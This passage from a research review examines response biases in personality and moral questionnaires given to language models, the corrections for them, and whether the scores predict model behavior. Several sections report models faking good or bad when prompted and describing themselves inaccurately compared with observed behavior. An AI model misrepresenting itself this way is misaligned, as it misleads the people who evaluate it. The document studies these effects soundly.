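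Ratings therefore have their own biases, and θ is itself a balanced average. Huang's standard for checking the yes/no scores relies on the same method as those scores.

In the more independent check, the model says in free text what it would do, and two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each judge which course of action it chose. Across 21 configurations and 23,035 replies, both judges found a clear choice in 97.5%. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and in all 159 disagreements one judge found a choice and the other did not. Changing the order in which a judge saw the options flipped none of 2,257 decisions.

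Huang also read 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' decisions. Huang and the judges almost always agreed about which side a committed reply took, but agreed less often about whether a reply was committed (88% with one judge and 78% with the other). Researchers should therefore count unclear replies separately instead of assigning them to a side.

The three methods gave similar results. In the typical configuration, the free-text decisions correlated 0.87 with the graded ratings across dilemmas and 0.87 with z. This is good evidence that the models order the dilemmas in a stable way and that flipping and averaging recovers most of that order. It is weaker evidence about the level of the scores, which a correlation doesn't test. Cheung and colleagues, for example, found that models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing. Such a preference would appear in the results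 of all three methods, and none of them could show whether it is a bias or the model's considered view.

Huang tested only familiar moral dilemmas, which the models may have seen in training. But the gap between answer formats also appears elsewhere. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* compared yes/no-style answers with continuous ones on value statements and text sentiment, and found a consistent negative bias.

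The free-text method is harder to apply to questionnaires. A dilemma has two courses of action, so a judge only has to say which one the model chose. For a personality item such as "Start conversations", the judge would have to place the reply on a five-point scale, where the difference between "Moderately Accurate" and "Very Accurate" is much easier to dispute. Huang's 99.3% agreement doesn't apply to that task, so researchers would have to measure agreement again.

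## Do corrected scores recover traits assigned to the model?

Huang checked his yes/no scores against ratings and free-text decisions, but nobody knows a model's true position on a moral dilemma, so all three methods could share an undetected error. Some researchers avoid this problem by assigning the trait themselves. For example, they describe a very talkative person to the model, or train the model to act like one, and give it the questionnaire. They compare the corrected score with the level they assigned.

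Researchers disagree about whether a correction needs to recover assigned traits. Salecha and colleagues, for example, judged reverse coding by how much it reduced the desirability shift. Suppose four respondents have traits of 2, 2, 4 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the second and fourth lean one point toward high answers. The table shows their scores under three methods, the third of which gives everyone a 3. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between score and trait.

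| Method | Trait 2 | Trait 2, lean 1 | Trait 4 | Trait 4, lean 1 | Effect of the lean | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items only | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Balanced items | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone gets 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last two methods both completely remove the effect of the lean, but giving everyone a 3 produces a larger error than making no correction. The difference is visible only when the scores are compared with the known traits.

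### Fifty personas, two instructions, two formats

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji ran the most complete test of this kind, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They invented 50 people and drew each person's target scores on the Big Five traits from a normal distribution in which the traits correlate as they do in human data. They assigned each score to one of nine levels and described it in a sentence of adjectives, using words such as "extremely", "very" or "a bit" to mark the level. Each persona consists of the person's five sentences and an instruction to answer as that person would.

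In December 2025, three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 played all 50 personas. As each persona, a model rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale and compared the same statements in the 30 desirability-matched pairs described earlier. It did this twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression, giving 180 answers per persona for each model and 81,000 overall.

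The researchers scored the ratings with a graded response model and the pairs with its Thurstonian counterpart. For each persona and trait, they then calculated how far the second instruction moved the score:

Δ = score when making a good impression − score when honest

d = average of Δ / standard deviation of Δ

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a move toward the desirable end. If the instruction raises the conscientiousness of three personas by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.2, and d is 3. If it raises them by 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the average is the same but d is 1. So d depends on both the size of the shift and how uniform it is across personas.

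Nine models and five traits give 45 values of d for each format. With ratings, all 45 were positive and statistically significant, and they were about as large as the effects psychologists find when they tell people to fake their answers. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant. Every model's overall shift was smaller, usually below 0.5, the point above which the researchers advise against using a format, but some models still shifted noticeably.

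Okada and colleagues correlated the honest scores with the targets across the 50 personas to check that the matched pairs still measured the assigned traits. Ratings often recovered the targets better, but for most models the correlation with matched pairs was still at least 0.50. The researchers therefore suggest ratings when a persona has no reason to distort its answers and the aim is to recover it as accurately as possible, and matched pairs when the setting puts pressure on the model to look good.

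### What the shift and the correlation can miss

The drop from 45 significant shifts to 4 overstates the improvement. With 50 personas, an effect of d = 0.4 has a p-value of about 0.007, which is not significant after correcting for 45 comparisons. Some of the other 41 shifts could therefore be real.

Noise also lowers d. Suppose every persona's true score moves by 0.5. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of Δ is 0.28 and d is 1.8. If the error is 0.4, d falls to 0.9, although the instruction has had the same effect. Thirty comparisons probably give noisier scores than 60 ratings, so the shorter test could explain some of the reduction in d. It can't explain all of it, because the profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers plot in units of the trait, also moved much less with pairs.

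The researchers point out that the difference in length lowers recovery for the pairs. If a set of answers correlates 0.89 with the target, half as many answers of the same quality would correlate about 0.82. They propose repeating the comparison with equal numbers of answers. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the lost recovery is due to forced choice itself.

The correlations are also hard to interpret. The researchers call 0.50 acceptable and 0.70 strong, but in the distribution from which they drew the personas, people who are high on one admirable trait tend to be high on the others. A questionnaire that measured only how admirable a persona is overall, and used that one score for all five traits, would therefore still correlate 0.67 with the targets on average. A questionnaire that measured the differences between a persona's traits perfectly but missed their overall level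 would correlate 0.74. Matched pairs are prone to missing the overall level, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that they measure how high a persona's traits are.

A correlation is also unaffected by any error that all the personas share. The scoring model can't be used to detect such an error either, because its zero is the average of all the answers, honest and faked, not the average of the targets.

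The most direct evidence would be the correlation between scores and targets when the model is trying to make a good impression, because that is when a correction is needed. The researchers define this measure but compare the formats only on honest answers. If faking raises every persona's score by about the same amount, ratings may recover the order of the personas as well as before. If it pushes all the scores to the top of the scale, ratings will recover very little of the order, and the pairs could do much better. The researchers have released their data, so someone else could calculate this correlation.

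### A staged bias and a familiar vocabulary

Telling a model to look good creates an artificial bias, which may be much stronger than the bias in ordinary questionnaires. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, using scenarios instead of self-ratings. Some prompts only implied that a certain kind of answer would help, for example by saying that the assessment was part of hiring for a psychological treatment center. Most models shifted as expected, scoring lower when looking good would help and higher when looking bad would. Telling the models outright to look bad had a much larger effect than implying that it would help.

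A strong instruction to fake is still a useful stress test, because a format that resists it will probably resist a hint too. But subtracting the honest score from the faked one removes any bias present in both. In Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4 shifted toward socially desirable answers without being asked to. A model that does the same under the honest instruction will have a smaller d and so appear less biased than it is.

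Another doubt is that a model whose persona says "You are extremely talkative" can answer the item "Don't talk a lot" by matching words. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports that established items contain wording that lets models recognize the trait being tested. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote personas to match people's scores on a short personality questionnaire, the EPQR-A, and the personas closely resembled the questionnaire's items.

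Word matching probably isn't the whole explanation there, because the personas' extraversion and neuroticism also correlated highly across the EPQR-A and a separate Big Five inventory. When the researchers asked for maximum neuroticism, the models toned it down, so a score below the target can be an accurate measurement of a milder persona. Okada and colleagues expect that personas conveyed less directly, for example through past conversations, would be harder to recover and might make the drawback of matched pairs more pronounced.

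### Personas in clinical questionnaires

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) assigned traits to models taking the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements. It combined 100 everyday descriptions of people with sentences about one of 15 characteristics, such as depression or cynicism, at three intensities. For depression, the opposite pole was "I am a positive person", the weak version described a passive attitude, and the strong version described a person with no illusions about success. This gave 45 variants of each description, so each model took the test as 4,500 characters, plus the 100 unmodified ones.

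In the large instruction-tuned models of the Qwen2 and Llama 3 families, scores moved in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time for the strong descriptions and 95% to 97% for the opposite ones. This is good evidence that the models respond to the content, but the standard is easy to meet. A depression score that should rise by 20 points passes if it rises by 1. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large the shift ought to be. The comparison also largely misses acquiescence, because a model that agrees too readily does so with and without the added sentences, and subtracting the scores removes most of the excess.

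The MMPI-2 has built-in scales for invalid answers. One of them detects pairs of opposite statements that get the same answer, which is the principle of balanced keying. It flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, an older open model that answered "true" 96% of the time, and the researchers dropped the model from the analysis instead of trying to correct its answers.

A correction that recovers the assigned total score could still misrepresent how people with that total answer each question. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who have the same total on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression scored from 0 to 3. Someone can reach a total of 9 by answering 1 to everything, or by answering 3 to three questions and 0 to the rest. The simulated patients' answers cluster at the severity the prompt implies, and this difference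 from real patients does not show up in the totals.

### Traits put in by training

Training can give a model a trait without putting a description in the prompt that the model could match against the items. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) built a small network that turns five target scores, each from 0 to 100, into 64 lists of numbers, which a language model reads before the conversation as if they were words. They trained the network on about 46,000 examples of dialogue from people or characters with known traits, and on answers to two Big Five questionnaires. They calculated the correct answers from the target scores. For example, if the target is 75 and the questionnaire uses a five-point scale, the model learns to answer 4 to a forward-keyed item and 2 to a reverse-keyed one.

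They then tested three open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters on two questionnaires that weren't in the training data. When they moved one trait's target from 0 to 100 and kept the others at 50, the correlation between target and score was 0.97 to 0.99. On 25 random profiles, the typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points. Always guessing 50 would give an error of 28.9, so the scores recover the level of the traits as well as their order.

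One of the other methods, tested on Llama 3, produced scores that correlated 0.74 with the target but had an error of 28.5, hardly better than always guessing 50. Both measures matter because the correlation alone would have made the recovery look strong.

These results support the training method more strongly than they support questionnaires. The model was trained to answer personality items without response bias, so it may have learned to fill in questionnaires consistently. The test questionnaires have equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and Cho and colleagues report only the balanced scores. Scoring the two kinds of item separately would show whether balancing improved the recovery or there was no bias to correct.

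A trait trained into a model can also serve as a known answer, but only if the training worked. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to have a personality scored strongly on a multiple-choice questionnaire, but weakly on situational questions and on an analysis of their writing. So even when a questionnaire score matches the target trait, the model may have learned little more than which options to pick.

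One line of research handles this better by measuring what the model learned separately from what it reports. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between pairs of options on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes, and the training data contained only the choices. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls the three resulting sets of weights target, behavioral and reported preferences. Target preferences are the weights assigned to the characters, behavioral preferences are estimated statistically from the model's new choices, and reported preferences are the model's own answers.

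In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the behavioral weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the targets in the two models, so the training mostly worked. The reported weights correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the behavioral ones, and extra training on accurate self-reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from stereotypes, and models without the training reported weights unrelated to the correct ones. The trained models might still be recalling facts about themselves stored during training rather than observing their own decisions, but for a questionnaire this matters less than whether the reports are accurate.

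A simpler version of this test uses risk-taking, a trait that personality researchers also study. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A risk-taking questionnaire should give such a model a higher score than the original model, and a good correction should preserve the difference.

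### Assigning the bias as well

All of these studies assign a trait, but most don't assign a response bias. A stronger test would assign both and then apply several corrections to the same answers. The training answers in *FATE-5* could be adapted for this. For a model with a target of 75 and a bias of one point toward high numbers, the researcher would train it to answer 5 to forward-keyed items and 3 to reverse-keyed ones, instead of the unbiased 4 and 2. The forward-keyed items alone would then give a score of 5, while balanced scoring would give 3 + (5 − 3)/2 = 4, which matches the target.

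Other versions of the model could learn to favor the first option, the word "no" or the more admirable answer. The researcher would combine each trait level with each bias and with no bias. For each combination, the researcher would score the answers uncorrected, with balanced items, with the printed scale reversed, with an acquiescence factor and with matched pairs, and report the error against the target. The versions with no bias matter because a correction can distort unbiased scores, as dividing by a label prior did for the undecided model in an earlier example.

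Simulating the answers with the additive model would take much less work, but it would favor corrections that assume the same equation. A trained language model might be more biased on vague items than on clear ones, or lose the bias when the options change from numbers to words. The researcher would also need to confirm that the model acquired the bias, for example with the earlier items about a made-up word.

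No published study appears to have done this. Okada and colleagues come closest, since they assign traits and add one deliberate bias, but they compare only one remedy with ordinary ratings. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, also simulate respondents who value a trait highly but whose circumstances pull their answers away from it, such as a conscientious person who is learning to enjoy disrupted routines. They did this to find items that still track the trait. For the Big Five, the chosen items ranked in the top 1% of all possible selections when judged by real people's answers.

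The disturbances in that study are part of the respondent's life, not habits of answering. The researchers used them to select items, not to test corrections, but they also asked every item with the options in both orders and averaged the two answers. Comparing that average with each order separately would have been a small version of the stronger test, although without a known bias.

### Why a persona says little about the default profile

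A correction that passed the stronger test would work for models that play assigned characters, so it would be useful for studies that simulate people. It might still fail to measure the profile of a model with no persona, because models probably differ from each other much less than personas do.

If a corrected questionnaire has a typical error of 0.5 and the personas' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the measured scores correlate 0.89 with the true ones. If the default profiles of different models have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same error lowers the correlation to 0.37. Such a small spread is realistic, because the trait estimates that Meyer and colleagues reported clustered near the midpoint. Bias outweighed trait even among their ten commercial models, though less strongly than among the open ones.

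Accurate answers with a persona also don't guarantee accurate answers without one, because the two tasks may work differently. A persona prompt contains the information needed to answer the questionnaire, and the model only has to apply it to each item. Without a persona, the model has to draw on what it learned in training, or treat an item about parties as not applicable.

Traits trained into a model come closer to the default case than personas do, especially if the trained difference is small. A researcher could train one copy of a model to be slightly more cautious than another, confirm the difference from the choices they make, and give both a risk questionnaire with no persona. If the corrected scores differ by about the right amount, the questionnaire can detect differences of that size between models. This would still not show that the original model's score was right, because its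 level of caution was never assigned. To check that score, the researcher would need to compare it with how the model behaves.

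## Do questionnaire scores agree with how models behave?

Even after response bias is removed, a questionnaire score may not predict what a model does when someone asks it for advice or a letter. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, argue that a test has little use as an evaluation tool if its scores don't match a model's behavior. Contreras instead offers his questionnaire as a way to study how training shapes the way models describe themselves. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents may not need the scores to predict behavior.

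### What the comparisons found

Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five replies to each request from each of his 25 models. People recruited online rated 300 of the 2,500 replies on the five qualities that his questionnaire measures: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Across the models, the questionnaire scores correlated only 0.09 with these ratings on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Three language models also rated the replies, and their ratings correlated 0.51 with people's, so the replies did differ in ways that outside observers could see.

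Guardedness gives the most informative comparison because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Those ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the questionnaire scores. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although the interval included zero.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares two rankings of ten values, or of the Big Five traits, within each of eight open models. One is based on the model's questionnaire scores, and the other on the probabilities the model assigns to prepared replies to 104 real requests from chat logs and advice columns. An earlier study identified which values and traits each reply expresses by having 681 people fill in questionnaires and rate how closely each reply resembled their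 own thinking.

Two questionnaires on the same values ranked them similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, and two Big Five questionnaires reached 0.77. The values questionnaires correlated only 0.28 and 0.31 with the models' replies, and the Big Five questionnaires only 0.11 and 0.26.

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores of 16 with their behavior. The behavioral tasks were writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighborhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The rank correlations between scores and behavior were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to look more prejudiced in the task. Scores on the different questionnaires still correlated with each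 other much as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, compared the Big Five Inventory-2 with 11 decision tasks in 14 models. In each task, the model chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains its choice. GPT-5.4 scores the number and the explanation together for one trait, from 1 to 5. The researchers convert these scores to match the distribution of people's scores and calculate

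gap = average over the five traits of (questionnaire score − decision score)²

The gap was 0.445 for people, a typical difference of 0.67 points. For the models it ranged from 0.189 to 2.170 (0.43 to 1.47 points), and 11 of the 14 had a larger gap than people. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the smallest gap. It scored close to 3 on every trait in the questionnaire, and its decision scores were also near the middle, so the two sets of scores agreed but showed little of a personality.

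### Whether response bias explains the gap

The four studies controlled response biases to very different degrees:

| Study | Tendency to agree | Order of the printed scale | Desirable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* | Reverse-keyed items in the Big Five questionnaires only | Both directions, averaged | Rewrote items to make the trait less obvious, as an extra test |
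| Jung and colleagues | 6 of 22 sexism items, 3 of 8 racism items and no morality items reverse-keyed | Reversed to measure consistency | No control |
| Contreras | About half of the original items reverse-keyed | One direction | Softened the wording of items |
| Yang and colleagues | Balanced keying | No control described | No control |

A tendency to agree can't be the main explanation in *ActTraitBench*, because balanced keying cancels it out of the trait scores. It also can't explain the result for values in the study of eight open models. The values questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, so a constant lean toward high answers raises all ten values equally and leaves their order unchanged. The Big Five results are less secure, because the 44-item inventory reverses four of its nine agreeableness items but only two of its ten openness items. A one-point lean toward high answers therefore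 raises agreeableness by 0.11 and openness by 0.60.

Bias could explain more of the result in Jung and colleagues' study. Ordinary scoring leaves about 45% of any bias toward agreement in the sexism scores and all of it in the morality scores. When the researchers reversed the order of the options on the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time, barely more than the 17% expected from choosing randomly among six options. Errors like this usually weaken a correlation, so they could hide a real link between scores and behavior, but they are less likely to produce a negative correlation.

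Contreras' scores are harder to judge because his scoring could have preserved a tendency to agree. He reversed any item that ran opposite to the rest of its group. If a tendency to agree produced the group, this would undo the reverse-scoring, and the score would simply measure agreement. He reports that forward and reverse items differ by at most 0.22 points within a group, which counts against this possibility unless models that tend to agree and models that tend to disagree canceled out in that figure. His verbosity scale, the only one that tracked behavior at all well, has almost no reverse-keyed items and so has the least protection against agreement bias.

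Socially desirable responding is a better candidate explanation for the gaps between questionnaire scores and decisions, since balanced keying doesn't remove it from the score. GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had two of the three largest gaps in *ActTraitBench*. On all five traits, both models scored closer to the desirable end on the questionnaire than in their decisions. GLM-5's neuroticism was 1.08 on the questionnaire, almost the lowest possible score, and 3.39 in its decisions. This difference accounts for about 60% of GLM-5's gap.

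*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gives more direct evidence by replacing obvious trait words in the items with descriptions of behavior. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Answers to items on the same trait became less consistent, which alone could mean that the new items were worse, but the questionnaires' average agreement with the replies rose for both values and traits. This suggests that some of the original consistency came from models recognizing what the items were testing, and that removing such cues makes the scores somewhat better at predicting behavior.

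### How good the behavioral measures are

A low correlation can also result from a flawed behavioral measure, as the reference letters show. Jung and colleagues counted words from five lists, such as "communal" words that letter writers use more often for women. For each list, they divided the odds of a listed word in one gender's letters by the odds in the other's, so that a ratio above 1 indicates stereotyping, and then averaged the five ratios. But the communal list includes "her" and "him" and not "his", so it counts possessive pronouns only in letters about women.

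Suppose a model writes the same 300-word letter for a woman and a man, changing only the pronouns. The woman's letter contains "her" 12 times, while the man's contains "him" four times and "his" eight times. If each letter has six other communal words, the counts are 18 and 10, because "his" is not counted, and the ratio is 1.85. Averaging this with four lists that show no difference gives a score of 1.17, although the model treated the two candidates identically. The models' actual scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so English grammar could account for a good part of them.

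The housing task has a different problem. Each model picked five neighborhoods from a list of 20, and the researchers compared the average prosperity of the neighborhoods suggested to white and Black users. A model that always picks the first five, or that knows nothing about the neighborhoods, would show no difference and look unbiased. The difference was 0.01 for the smallest Gemma model, 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more bias in their recommendations. If larger models are both better at recognizing a racist statement and better informed about cities, model size may partly explain the negative correlation.

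Position and label biases can affect any behavioral test that offers a list of options. Meyer and colleagues found substantial response bias in a set of risk measures that included gambling tasks. Asking for a number from 0 to 99 avoids lettered options, but a model can still favor certain numbers.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* scores behavior by adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, which favors short replies. When the researchers used the average per token instead, the questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the replies. A more serious problem is that the trait a reply expresses explained no more of the variation in its probability than a random label would. The researchers take this as evidence that the consistency in the questionnaires doesn't come from stable dispositions. They may be right,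 but the result also means that a trait score based on half of the replies might not agree with one based on the other half, and then no questionnaire could correlate strongly with the trait score.

Contreras measured this kind of unreliability by splitting each model's human ratings into two halves. The estimated reliability of the full ratings was between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the quality, so even a perfect questionnaire would have correlated only 0.55 to 0.78 with them. After he corrected for this limit, the correlation for verbosity rose to 0.71, but the estimates for the other four qualities were still between −0.18 and 0.26. Noisy ratings therefore don't explain most of the disagreement he found between questionnaire scores and ratings. The choice of requests might explain some of it, because the correlation for guardedness was 0.35 instead of −0.14 on the four requests he designed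 to bring it out. But four requests provide little data, and the interval for that correlation also included zero.

Agreement also depends on who does the rating. The questionnaire's responsiveness scores correlated 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. The language models' verbosity ratings also correlated much more strongly with reply length (0.87) than people's did (0.44).

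### The gap in people

People don't always behave as their questionnaire answers suggest either. Yang and colleagues gave their tasks to 94 people (47 for two of the tasks), and the correlations between a task and the matching part of the questionnaire ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. These figures are probably too high, because they rewrote or replaced tasks over three rounds until each one correlated significantly with the questionnaire. A single decision depends on many things besides personality, so a correlation of only 0.3 with one task isn't a good reason to reject a questionnaire for models.

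Some results for models still show less agreement than the results for people. The average correlation of 0.09 that Contreras found, and even the 0.18 at the top of its interval, are lower than the weakest of these human correlations, although his tasks were different, so the comparison is only rough. In *ActTraitBench*, individual people's differences between questionnaire and decision scores mostly canceled out, leaving average differences of no more than 0.18 points on any trait, while several models shifted by more than a point. However, the human averages agree almost automatically because *ActTraitBench* converted the decision scores to match the distribution of people's questionnaire scores.

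*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* checks its replies with human participants. People who scored higher on a value or trait in the questionnaires gave higher ratings to replies that express it, and this held for people whose data the researchers hadn't used to link replies to traits. So the replies and the questionnaires have something in common. But the ratings were also self-reports, because people rated how much each reply resembled their own thinking. Asking them to write replies would have matched the test for models more closely.

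The human findings suggest that a questionnaire should predict models' behavior about as well as it predicts people's on the same tasks, which is a more reasonable standard than perfect agreement. *ActTraitBench* comes closest to allowing this comparison, but its main measure is the size of the gap. Correlations for each trait across its 14 models would be easier to compare with the human correlations, although 14 models would give only rough estimates.

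### Testing the corrections against behavior

None of the four studies scores the same models with and without each correction in this report and checks which version best predicts behavior. A researcher could start with the answers and ratings that Contreras has released. Each of his 12 original themes has 20 rating items. They could score a theme, such as refusing requests, from the forward-keyed items alone, the reverse-keyed items alone, and both together, then correlate each version with people's ratings of guardedness.

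His revisions show that scoring can change the result. An earlier version of his analysis scored some items in the wrong direction within their groups and found a positive correlation between self-described and observed guardedness. That correlation disappeared when he fixed the scoring, and the average correlation across the five qualities remained weak.

A new study could add the other corrections by asking each item with the printed scale in both directions and including desirability-matched pairs. The behavioral tasks would need shuffled options, human raters and enough requests to make the ratings reliable. The researcher should choose the tasks before seeing any questionnaire scores, because with enough tasks, one of them will make any given correction look better by chance.

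The main obstacle is the number of models needed. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Comparing two versions of a score takes more. If the uncorrected score correlates 0.20 with behavior, the corrected one 0.40, and the two 0.70 with each other, a study would need more than 100 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Models from the same company are also too similar to count as fully independent. Training copies of one model to have different trait levels, as in the studies of assigned traits, would be an easier way to get enough variation.

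A model that agrees with every statement in a questionnaire may also be quick to agree with its users or carry out doubtful requests. A score corrected for this tendency might then predict such behavior less well than the uncorrected score. The researcher should therefore correlate both the estimated bias b and the trait θ with behavior. If b predicts how readily a model gives in to its users, it is a useful measurement even though it distorts the extraversion score.
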